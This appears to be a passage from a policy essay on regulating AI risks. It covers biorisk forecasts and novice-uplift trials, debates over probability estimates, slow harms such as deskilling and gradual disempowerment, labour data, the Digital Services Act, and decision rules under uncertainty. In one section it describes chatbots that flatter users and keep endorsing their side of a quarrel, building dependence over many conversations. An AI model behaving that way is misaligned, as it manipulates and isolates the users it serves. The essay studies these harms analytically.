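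The reviewers were six specialists and five superforecasters. As a group they came close to Righetti's figures, but they had read a draft of his reasoning first, so their agreement is only weak confirmation. They also disagreed widely with one another, and on some factors two reviewers gave ranges that did not overlap.

A larger panel answered without seeing his estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. The panel estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, gained certain abilities.

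| Who estimated | Event | AI advance | Yearly probability without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic from a lone attacker, at least 10,000 deaths | Helps graduates make a virus and plan an attack | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers, median | As above | As above | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Any human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | Matches a top team of virologists on a written test | 0.3% | 1.5% |
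| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | As above | Enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 0.3% | 1.25%, or 0.4% with safeguards |

The safeguards in the last row are measures to stop people from getting round a model's refusals, together with a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% estimate is down from 1.25%, since the 1.5% in the row above belongs to a different scenario. The experts judged that the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. This may be the most useful result for someone drafting a rule, because it links the risk to two specific duties.

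The two studies give similar probabilities, 1.0% and 1.5%, but for different events, so they don't measure the same risk. The Institute's panel counted only larger epidemics, which should lower the probability, but it included those with any human cause, which should raise it.

### What a trial with novices can settle

Some of the numbers in these models can be measured. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology (2026)* describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with help from mid-2025 AI models. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group, and independent judges decided who had succeeded. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants. The trial found no significant difference between the groups in how many novices completed the work.

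This is evidence against inferring danger directly from test scores. Language models were already beating experts on written questions about laboratory methods, and people had reason to think that a novice with such a model would do much better at laboratory work. A regulator who had assumed this should lower the estimated probability of that step, at least for those models and users.

A null result doesn't mean the effect was zero. If the groups were about equal in size and roughly one person in twenty finished in each, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about seven percentage points either way. That would count against the ten-point rise in Righetti's scenario but would not exclude a five-point rise. In his model, some 20 million graduates have the means to try, so a five-point rise would mean a million more people with the necessary skill.

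The trial also did not measure how much AI helps a trained biologist, who starts much closer to success, or someone willing to keep trying for a year. It could not test whether AI makes people more willing to attempt an attack. Developers have since replaced the models it used with more capable ones, so its result becomes less informative with each release.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)* reports, in contrast, that people with little training in biology performed at or above expert level on computer-based tasks when they used language models. Both findings can be true, because a model may supply the knowledge that a novice lacks but not the manual skill. In that case, laboratory work is the step that limits the risk, and the one that should keep being tested.

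The trial also gives a reason to doubt one of the estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The experts' estimate of 1.5% applied if AI matched top virologists on a written test, which OpenAI's o3 model had done by April 2025. Their estimate of 1.25% applied if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, and the trial suggests that models of mid-2025 were far from doing so. Experts who gave 1.5% may have assumed that a model able to pass the test could also teach laboratory work well. If so, their estimate was too high for the first models that passed the test.

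### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no set of similar events and no accepted theory from which to estimate the probability of human extinction from AI. Insurers, by contrast, can use records of similar events, and astronomers can use physics to estimate the chance of an asteroid strike. In their view, an estimate for extinction from AI can rest only on personal judgement, and stating it as a percentage makes it look more solid than it is.

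They add that nobody can find out whose judgement to trust. A weather forecaster who says 70% hundreds of times builds up a record, but a record on rare events takes far longer to build. Suppose two people each forecast 100 unrelated events, one giving every event a probability of 1% and the other 0.1%. The chance that none of the events happens is 37% if the higher figure is right and 90% if the lower one is. If none happens, the result favours the lower figure by only about two and a half to one, although the two figures differ tenfold. A good record of forecasting elections doesn't show whom to trust either, because the skill may not carry over to events that almost never happen.

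Probability estimates for rare attacks are hard to test. In a 2005 survey for the US senator Richard Lugar, which Righetti cites, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Insurgents in Iraq used chlorine in truck bombs in 2007, but nobody carried out a nuclear attack, so whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as an attack. Even if no attack had happened, that would not have proved a single 50% forecast wrong. Righetti also notes that two researchers used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions.

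Forecasters can still disagree widely after they have had time to discuss the evidence. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together about 170 people, half superforecasters and half specialists, and paid them to forecast well. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk (2023)* treats the tournament's forecasts as probably the best available on biological catastrophes, but acknowledges substantial disagreement between the two groups. The median forecast for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters.

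Forecasters have also been wrong about AI, in this case by not being concerned enough. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought that AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. The Institute's own check found that AI had done so within months of the survey. A regulator who relied on the panel's dates would have scheduled safeguards at least five years late. The panel's risk estimates could still be reasonable, because they were conditional on AI gaining the ability, regardless of when.

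### Replies to the objection

Supporters of numerical estimates generally accept that the numbers are uncertain. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing estimates lets experts find exactly where they disagree, which is difficult when one says "significant risk" and another says "limited risk". In Righetti's work, for example, answers to one question about whether an outbreak would take off clustered around two opposite views. When he looked at the explanations, he found that some participants had understood the question differently, which two experts might never have noticed if both had written "moderate".

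Murray and colleagues also value numerical estimates because later events can show that they are wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage from a type of cyberattack tenfold, and yearly losses barely change, somebody has to review the model. This check works for common attacks, but for an epidemic it works only on individual steps, such as laboratory success, because a few years without an epidemic would provide very little evidence about the overall estimate.

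Many decisions also don't need a precise figure. Wisakanto and colleagues use coarse bands instead of exact probabilities, and each band spans a wide range of odds. Suppose a safeguard is worthwhile whenever the yearly risk is above 0.1%. Every value in Righetti's 90% range with the AI advance, from 0.15% to 13%, would justify the safeguard. If it were worthwhile only above 2%, the range would include values on both sides of the threshold, and an official who cited the central estimate of 1.0% as a reason to reject the safeguard would be hiding that uncertainty.

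The last reply is that a regulator who refuses to estimate a risk still has to make a judgement about it. An official who lets a company release a model without safeguards is treating the risk as acceptable, and one who blocks the release is treating it as too high. This is true, but the decision implies only that the official puts the risk above or below some level, and Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably say that writing "0.6%" adds false precision to that.

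Their objection is strongest against its original target, a single probability for human extinction. It is weaker against the epidemic models, where researchers have begun to measure some of the factors. But it applies almost fully to the estimate of how many people would want to cause an epidemic. Because the models multiply that estimate by all the other factors, its uncertainty limits how far anyone can trust the result. None of these methods is accurate enough to support a law that allows a release at 0.9% and prohibits it at 1.1%. Developers could, however, publish the range, the assumption that affects it most and the test that could narrow it, and a law could require them to do so.

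## Assessing harms that build up slowly

Murray and colleagues' method for cyberattacks starts by counting attackers and attempts, and they don't claim it works for diffuse risks such as labour market disruption. There is nothing comparable to count in the hospital where doctors forget how to read scans without software.

An analyst could pick an arbitrary start, such as the day the hospital bought the software, but would still face two problems. First, the decline has several causes, including heavier workloads and smaller training budgets. Second, people adapt. Some doctors will notice their skills declining and practise, while a hospital that trusts its software may train fewer doctors.

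Regulated companies also adapt. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) warns that compliance can rise while the harm moves to where nobody is monitoring it, and concludes that better risk models cannot solve the problem. That goes too far if it means giving up on assessment, because a regulator can measure a decline without modelling all its causes, just as a doctor can track a patient's weight loss before knowing the cause.

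### How small effects might add up

An assistant that reassures a user once has probably done no harm. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe how harm might build up over many conversations. The assistant keeps accepting the user's account of a quarrel, so the user comes back and reveals more. If the assistant has a memory, it can use those details to tailor its next answer, and the user may find other views harder to consider. A reviewer who checked the replies one by one might approve them all. Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for assessors' tendency to concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents, and to underestimate harms that depend on a history of use.

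Li and colleagues draw mostly on evidence from social media, where people who receive approval for expressing outrage become more likely to express it again. They say this evidence shows what to look for but does not prove that chatbots have the same effects. The evidence on chatbots is thinner and mixed. They cite a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which flattering chatbots made people less satisfied with human company. In a four-week trial, Fang and colleagues found no significant effect from the type of chatbot or conversation they assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already unhappy. So far, the evidence is a good reason to study long-term use but only weakly supports restricting it.

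Some harms matter to a whole society even if no individual has much reason to complain. In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) gives the example of a biased facial recognition system. It harms the people it treats unfairly, but it also damages everyone's interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, including people it never scans. She calls this societal harm and explains why individual lawsuits rarely prevent it. Like Kolt, she points out that victims may be unable to prove the harm or may have lost too little to sue. She adds that some people consent to the practice because they benefit from it, although others bear part of the harm.

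Another of Smuha's examples resembles the ministry that can no longer judge its software's assessments. Officials with a large backlog approve outputs they lack the knowledge to check, and citizens no longer have officials who can answer for a decision's legality. But Smuha defines harm as a *wrongful* setback to an interest, and every step may have been lawful and sensible in the ministry's case. Her definition therefore fits the discriminatory system better than the slow loss of skill.

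Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the ministry's problem to entire economies and states. They argue that these systems serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work. The causal steps are roughly these:

1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most kinds of work, including decision-making.
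2. Companies and governments that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't.
3. Wages and income taxes shrink, so companies depend less on workers and governments depend less on citizens.
4. Whoever gains influence in one area uses it in others, for example when companies enriched by AI lobby for rules that favour more automation.
5. People can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable to reverse the change.

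This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. The first step is still a forecast. For the third, Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. The comparison gives the step some support, but Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil revenue, so the outcome probably depends on the institutions a country has when the money arrives.

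Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how slow damage could end in a sudden catastrophe. In her accumulative hypothesis, small disruptions spread through connected systems and reinforce one another. Society becomes less able to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040 after years of manipulation, surveillance, insecure devices and job losses, an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents, markets crash, and riots and wars follow.

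An ordinary risk model could include that cyberattack, and even a law limited to single incidents might count it, but the model would usually miss that an attack of the same size could do more damage as society becomes less able to recover. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance each year and would cost $10 billion in a society that recovers quickly, but $40 billion in one that does not. The expected loss rises from $100 million a year to $400 million, even though the attackers and their tools have not changed. Assessors can therefore include part of Kasirzadeh's argument in an event-based model by re-estimating the severity every few years.

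Kasirzadeh considers the objection that societies have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. This reply is incomplete, because the same connections also helped vaccines to spread. She also considers the objection that accumulated effects are too complex to track, and replies that the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. But she leaves open which warning signs would show that a critical threshold was near, and regulators can't enforce a threshold without knowing where it is.

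### Whether people would correct course

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both model only the feedback that makes matters worse. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist.

The criticism is fair about emphasis but a little too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss several corrections that they expect to backfire. For example, if a government taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income, people would keep their purchasing power but depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. This shows that a correction can fail, but it doesn't show that corrections usually do. Jedlička's alternative is not especially reassuring either, since he thinks the conflict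 over AI could cause some of the worst disruption.

Institutions have a better chance of correcting course if somebody measures the decline while they can still reverse it, and a regulator can arrange for that measurement without settling the larger argument.

### Measuring a slow decline

For the hospital, an assessment could go as follows:

1. **Choose an outcome.** Unaided accuracy matters because software can fail, and because a doctor who can't read a scan can't catch the software's mistakes. If neither were a concern, losing the skill might do no harm.
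2. **Fix a baseline.** The hospital tests its doctors before most of them use the software. Once everyone relies on it, nobody can recover the missing measurement.
3. **Select indicators.** Accuracy on scans with known diagnoses measures the outcome directly. Hours of unaided practice and the number of trainees may give earlier warning.
4. **Follow cohorts.** The hospital tests the same doctors repeatedly and reports each year's recruits separately.
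5. **Compare exposed and unexposed groups.** If accuracy falls by ten points in hospitals with the software and by four in similar hospitals without it, the software may account for six.
6. **Set a cumulative trigger.** The regulator decides in advance how far below the baseline accuracy may fall, and what happens then.

Cohorts matter because the average can fall even if no doctor gets worse. Suppose that, without help, experienced doctors read 90% of scans correctly and recruits trained with the software read 70% correctly. If these recruits replace 5% of the hospital's staff each year, the average drops by one percentage point a year. Refresher courses for the experienced doctors would not stop this decline, because the fault is in the recruits' training.

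Comparison groups are easiest to arrange during a staggered rollout, especially if a health ministry chooses at random which hospitals get the software first. A single ministry using AI in its own work has no such comparison group, though it could compare its departments. For whole economies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. All three can rise without people losing control, so they are better for prompting an investigation than for proving harm.

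Alarms usually measure the change from one year to the next, which works badly for harms that build up slowly. If a skill declines by 2% a year, only about 67% of it is left after 20 years (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), but an alarm set at a 5% yearly fall would never go off. A cumulative alarm set at 10% below the original baseline would go off in the sixth year, when the remaining share falls to 89%.

Random variation can also hide a decline in year-to-year comparisons. Suppose the hospital uses 1,000 test readings a year and its doctors start at 90% accuracy. After one year of 2% decline, accuracy is 88.2%. That fall of 1.8 percentage points could easily be chance, because the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 2.7 points. After five years, accuracy is about 81%, a fall of nearly nine points, which is well outside the margin. The true margins would be somewhat wider because readings by the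 same doctor tend to be similar, but comparing each year with the baseline would still reveal the decline much sooner than comparing it with the year before.

Hospitals might respond by drilling doctors for the test, which is the kind of adaptation Paz warns about. Unannounced tests with new scans would make that harder. The trigger should also lead to a remedy that suits the harm, such as having doctors read scans without the software one day a month. Banning software that helps patients could easily do more damage than the lost skill.

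### Young workers in AI-exposed jobs

Employment is a useful test of this procedure because payroll records already provide a baseline. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains that several studies of this kind combine employment records with a measure of each occupation's exposure to AI. Such a measure may show which tasks AI could do, but not whether a particular employer uses AI.

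In their August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. The 19% gap comes from dividing 0.89 by 1.10, which gives 0.81. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Most of the change comes from employers hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them leaving their jobs.

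Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts early, descriptive indicators and make no causal claim. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version that reported a 16% decline, agree that young workers in these fields are struggling but consider it a mistake to blame AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' own checks offer some support for both views.

| Rival explanation | In its favour | Against it |
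|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Rates rose sharply in 2022 | The gap remains after controls for exposure to rates, and kept widening long after rates peaked |
| A slump in the technology industry | Many exposed jobs involve computing | The gap remains without technology firms and computer occupations |
| Remote work | People can do many exposed jobs from home | The gap remains after controls for remote work |
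| Education | The gap shrinks after controls for education levels | AI may work through education, by replacing knowledge that graduates learn from books |
| Earlier trends | Exposed and less-exposed jobs had already diverged around the pandemic | By November 2022 their relative position was roughly back to its pre-pandemic level |
| An unusual sample | The gap is larger than in national surveys | Government records show a similar raw pattern |

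The best evidence for AI's involvement is that employment declines are concentrated where people use it to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to assist workers. Interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because the same result fits both explanations. The timing also raises doubts about AI's role. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar effects in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, but ChatGPT was only released at the end of that November.

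People who switch occupations also complicate the comparison. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a less-exposed job instead. That lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other, so the same person widens the gap twice. The 19% therefore does not measure the share of young people whom AI has put out of work. AI probably explains part of the gap, but the data do not show how much.

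A regulator can also learn from how the headline figure changed. Earlier versions reported declines of 13% and then 16%, after adjusting for shocks to individual firms. The new version uses the simpler gap, which was already 15% in July 2025. Comparing the first headline figure with the latest suggests a rise of six percentage points, but the like-for-like rise is four. A law should therefore specify the formula for its indicator and require officials to recalculate earlier years if they change it.

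A trigger set at a 10% gap would have been met by July 2025, before anyone had settled the cause. Acting that early would be reasonable if the trigger only started an inquiry or paid for better data, but a costly duty on employers should require stronger causal evidence. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that already tracks employment each month by age and exposure, so regular updates would cost little.

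### Yearly assessments under the Digital Services Act

The EU already requires some companies to assess slow harms every year. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must examine four groups of systemic risk: illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public debate, and harm to public health and minors, including behavioural addiction. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) think this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act. The Digital Services Act does not require the risk to come from the most advanced products or to affect the market. Those two conditions make it doubtful that the AI Act covers slow harms.

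The clearest success involved an app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024, which rewarded people for watching videos. The European Commission opened proceedings on the ground that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of addiction before the launch, as the law requires for major new features. That August, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the reward scheme from the EU. Officials did not have to prove that the scheme had made anyone ill, which is an advantage when harms take years to appear.

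It is unclear whether the yearly assessments have reduced any existing diffuse harm, and the law's design makes this hard to find out. Every platform above the size threshold must carry out the assessments, so there is no similar group of European platforms to compare them with. The law sets no common baseline or indicator for addiction or the quality of public debate. Companies have to keep the supporting documents for only three years, although some of these harms may take a decade to show.

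Other critics cited by Hacker and colleagues worry that the law never defines systemic risk, which leaves its meaning open to political pressure and negotiation with the companies. Experts from different disciplines can also model the same risk in incompatible ways, and regulators have no principled way to choose between the models. Agreed indicators would help with both problems, though choosing them would also be political.

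The assessments matter more for AI as platforms add chatbots and AI-written summaries. Under the AI Act's preamble, a large platform that has met its risk-management duties under the Digital Services Act is presumed to have met the corresponding duties under the AI Act, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues accept this only if platforms assess the AI model and the platform together, since a search engine can spread a model's error to millions of people.

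The Digital Services Act does not cover the hospital or the ministry because neither is an online platform. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), describes the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems as a blind spot in EU rules. That overstates the gap for large platforms, but it is accurate for most other organisations that use AI.

### Which law suits which harm

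Risk regulation works best for slow harms that a particular organisation can reduce by changing a product, or how people use it, without losing most of the product's benefit. Other slow harms need different kinds of law.

| Slow harm | Who could reduce it | Most suitable law |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors lose the ability to read scans | The hospital, through tests and unaided practice | Risk regulation of healthcare |
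| Chatbot users become isolated or dependent | The developer, by changing the chatbot's memory and style | Risk regulation of products |
| Employers offer fewer entry-level jobs | No single employer | Labour and education law |
| A few suppliers come to control essential AI services | Competition authorities | Competition law |
| Officials can no longer judge their software's decisions | Governments, legislatures and courts | Administrative and constitutional law |

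Li and colleagues would match the evidence required for a chatbot to its use, so a tool for one isolated task would need less study than a persistent personal adviser. This answers much of the complaint that long studies delay useful products. They also warn that looking for harmful patterns can require access to very private conversations, so a law should limit what developers collect and how long they keep it.

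An employer that hires one fewer graduate has not necessarily done anything wrong, and there may be no defect in its software to correct. But if many employers do the same, the harm appears ten years later as a shortage of experienced workers. Each employer would rather let the others pay for training. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace, perhaps before AI can replace them. Public money for apprenticeships, or a training levy on all employers, would address this lack of investment more directly than a risk assessment of the software.

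Regulating the supplier could even make things worse for the ministry, because the more accurate the software becomes, the less reason officials have to check it and the faster they lose the ability to do so. Administrative law can instead require a named official to explain each important decision without relying on the software's recommendation, and let courts overturn decisions that nobody can explain. Smuha would also let people demand information and go to court without proving personal harm, as environmental law sometimes allows. Legislators should adopt such rules while the ministry still has officials who can do the work unaided, because those officials will have to train their successors.

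## Choosing a decision rule when the probability is unknown

A regulator who has only a wide range of estimates must still decide whether to restrict an activity. The usual method is cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies have had to use since 1981 to justify major rules to a White House office. But Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) points out that the technique falls short when analysts cannot quantify probabilities with reasonable confidence. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases but have not agreed on one.

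### One precaution under four rules

Suppose a precaution costs 1 (a billion dollars, say) and would cut the loss from a catastrophe from 1,000 to 200. If the catastrophe has probability *p*, the expected loss is 1,000*p* without the precaution and 1 + 200*p* with it. These are equal when 800*p* = 1, so the break-even probability is 1/800, or 0.125%. In general, if a precaution costs *C* and reduces the loss from *L* to *M*, the break-even probability is

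*p*\* = *C* / (*L* − *M*).

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends break-even analysis when officials know the limits of a range but nothing about the probabilities within it. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. But if expert estimates of *p* run from 0.01% to 1%, the precaution is worth its cost at the top of the range but not at the bottom, so the regulator needs another decision rule.

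Under the expected-value rule, the regulator uses a single probability and chooses the option with the smaller expected loss. If one expert says 0.01%, another says 1% and both seem equally credible, the average is 0.505%. The expected loss is then 5.05 without the precaution and 2.01 with it, so the regulator should buy the precaution. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which is 0.1% here and would lead to the opposite decision. The ordinary average is right here because expected loss rises in direct proportion to *p*. It also gives high estimates a lot of influence, so a regulator who puts only 12% of the weight on the higher estimate should still buy the precaution.

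Maximin, which Tokson recommends for AI, means choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. The worst outcome is a loss of 1,000 without the precaution and 201 with it, so the regulator would buy the precaution even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion. The regulator would still buy it even at a price of 790, because the worst outcome would be a loss of 990 with the precaution and 1,000 without it. At that price, the catastrophe would have to be almost 99% likely for the purchase to reduce the expected loss.

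A regulator can avoid that result by using minimax regret, which selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between the loss that occurs and the loss under the best choice for that outcome. If no catastrophe happens, a regulator who bought the precaution has a regret of 1. If one does happen, a regulator who did not buy it loses 1,000 instead of 201, a regret of 799. The regulator therefore buys the precaution. At a price of 790, the regulator would refuse, because buying could lead to a regret of 790, compared with at most 10 from going without.

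Under minimax regret, the regulator would pay up to 400, the same as if the catastrophe had an even chance of happening. Some theorists defend assigning equal odds directly, under the principle of insufficient reason. Sunstein calls this essentially arbitrary, and the example supports his view, because adding a third possible outcome, such as a narrow escape, would lower the odds of catastrophe to one in three. It makes more sense to compare regrets across the experts' estimates. If 0.01% is correct, buying raises the expected loss by 0.92. If 1% is correct, not buying raises it by 7. The regulator should therefore buy, but pay no more than about 4.

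Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed robust decision-making for long-term planning. Analysts test each option under many sets of assumptions, find where it fails, and try to improve it. They first have to define failure. If it means an expected loss above 4, going without the precaution fails once *p* exceeds 0.4%, while buying it works up to 1.5%, which is above the experts' range.

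The analysts would then look for a better option than either, such as a test costing 0.2 that could show which expert was right. A regulator who ran the test, and took the precaution only if the higher estimate was correct, would never be more than 0.2 worse off than with perfect knowledge. This works only if the catastrophe doesn't happen during the test. American guidance in force until 2023 let agencies defer a decision while they gathered data, but warned that delay has costs. As Sunstein notes, an agency that knows too little to estimate a risk will probably also know too little to estimate the cost of waiting.

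| Rule | What the regulator compares | Without the precaution | With it | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, low estimate | Expected loss at 0.01% | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.08 |
| Expected value, high estimate | Expected loss at 1% | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Expected value, average | Expected loss at 0.505% | 5.05 | 2.01 | 4.04 |
| Maximin | Loss in the worst outcome | 1,000 | 201 | 800 |
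| Minimax regret over outcomes | Largest regret | 799 | 1 | 400 |
| Minimax regret over estimates | Largest regret | 7 | 0.92 | 4.04 |
| Robust decision-making | Highest *p* that keeps expected loss within 4 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 2, to stay within 4 at *p* = 1% |

Only a regulator who trusts the low estimate would refuse to pay 1. The main disagreement is about how much to pay, and the answers range from 0.08 to 800. If a law tells officials to "take precautions" without naming a decision rule, they can choose any amount in that ten-thousandfold range.

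Minimax regret over the estimates is probably the easiest of these rules to defend in public, because it counts the harm from both possible mistakes and doesn't require officials to decide how likely each expert is to be right. But a single outlier can determine the result. If one more expert said 10%, the highest acceptable price would rise from about 4 to about 40. Officials would therefore have to decide whose estimates to include before seeing them.

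### The precautionary principle

The weak form of the precautionary principle is that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, uses similar wording but limits it to cost-effective measures. The strong form requires anyone who proposes a risky activity to prove that it is safe before going ahead.

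Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply the principle to human extinction from AI. They argue that it is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to act even though scientists disagree about the probability. Their main statement of it is close to the weak form, but they also describe it as a call for "extreme caution" whenever the probability of serious harm is unclear, which is a much more demanding standard. A regulator could accept the weak form and still reject the precaution in the example as too expensive, because the weak form rules out only one excuse for inaction.

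Sunstein's objection to the strong form is that it forbids every option, including regulation. A ban on scan-reading software might lead to the deaths of patients whose tumours the software would have found, so nobody can prove that the ban is safe. Sunstein (2005) reports a similar dispute over genetically modified crops, in which many Europeans argued that the uncertain consequences justified strict regulation, while many Americans replied that the likely benefits were far greater than the likely harms. Strict rules might also deprive very poor people of cheap food. People who rely on the strong form therefore have to choose which dangers to consider, without guidance from the principle.

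The objection defeats a literal reading but is weaker against licensing. America's Food and Drug Administration, for example, puts the burden of proof on the applicant but still approves medicines with serious side effects if they do enough good.

Sunstein would keep a narrower version of the principle. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, quotes his suggestion to recast it as an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. He thinks maximin is sometimes reasonable for those risks.

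### When maximin is reasonable

The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin suited unusual situations in which the person choosing has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the other options. Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, gives an example in which one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Trying for the extra $50 would be foolhardy without any idea of the odds. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic.

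Critics call this trivial, since nobody needs a theory to justify removing a possible catastrophe at almost no cost. Sunstein agrees that precautions seldom cost so little. In *Maximin* (2020), he argues that the rule is generally a bad idea for regulators because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he lists four conditions that make it attractive. In the first two, the worst outcome is either very bad and fairly likely, or unlikely but bad enough to justify the expense of a precaution, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already support acting. In the third, regulators cannot assign any probabilities. In the fourth, the risks have "fat tails", which means that extreme outcomes are more likely than usual.

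Sunstein's 2024 essay gives more specific conditions for using maximin, which officials can often judge without probabilities. The rule makes most sense when the worst outcome of one option is much worse than that of the other, the possible gains are similar, and caution does not cost a great deal. If a new technology might either bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million, maximin would lead to a ban, even though most governments could easily bear the loss. Sunstein also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes with unknown odds, alongside other serious dangers with probabilities as high as 90%. If it spent whatever was necessary on the possible catastrophes, it might have nothing left for the likelier dangers.

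Some economists reject this discussion because they think people always have probabilities in mind. Milton Friedman wrote that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein replies that one could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors behave around cars and strangers, but this wouldn't show that the dogs face no real uncertainty. He concedes that cases with no usable range of probabilities are rare.

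Righetti's range for the annual probability of an AI-assisted epidemic, given the AI advance and no new safeguards, is 0.15% to 13%. A regulator can compare the regret of each policy across that range, so it doesn't need maximin. Nobody has a credible range for the probability that a ministry loses its ability to judge its own decisions. But having some officials keep doing assessments by hand would cost little and give up hardly any of the software's benefits, which comes close to the situation in which Rawls thought maximin was reasonable.

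### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a very cautious position by a different route, starting from expected value. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, was mainly concerned with global warming, but he included "runaway computer systems" among the few other dangers that might be comparable. His "dismal theorem" works roughly like this:

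1. Losing money hurts more the poorer people already are. On a common assumption in economics, halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them.
2. Nobody knows exactly how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Analysts estimate the spread from limited data, so they have to allow for the possibility that it is larger than it looks.
3. That allowance gives the probability distribution a fat tail, which means that the probability falls only slowly as outcomes get worse.
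4. Far enough into the tail, the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks. Each further step then adds more to the expected loss than the one before, and the total has no limit.

The theorem is about the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption, which determines how much people should give up now to protect the future.

Expected loss depends on the shape of the tail, meaning how quickly probability falls as disasters get larger. A 0.1% chance of losing 1,000 adds 1 to the expected loss. If a disaster ten times as large is always 100 times less likely, the larger disasters add 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and the total stays below 1.12. If it is only five times less likely, they add 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total grows without limit.

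More data would not remove the problem, because extreme outcomes hardly ever appear in a finite record. An analyst can make the total finite by capping the worst possible loss, as Weitzman did, but the answer then depends on the cap. He based his cap on the value people place on reducing their own risk of death, and considered versions in which the worst case destroys 99% or 99.9% of consumption. On the assumption in step 1, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much after a 99.9% loss as after a 99% loss. Weitzman doubted that anyone could say which cap was right.

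Weitzman thought governments should keep using cost-benefit analysis and judge case by case how far the theorem applies. For example, astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to put the chance of a large asteroid strike very low, but nobody has observed earlier warming as fast as today's. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

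### Nordhaus's reply

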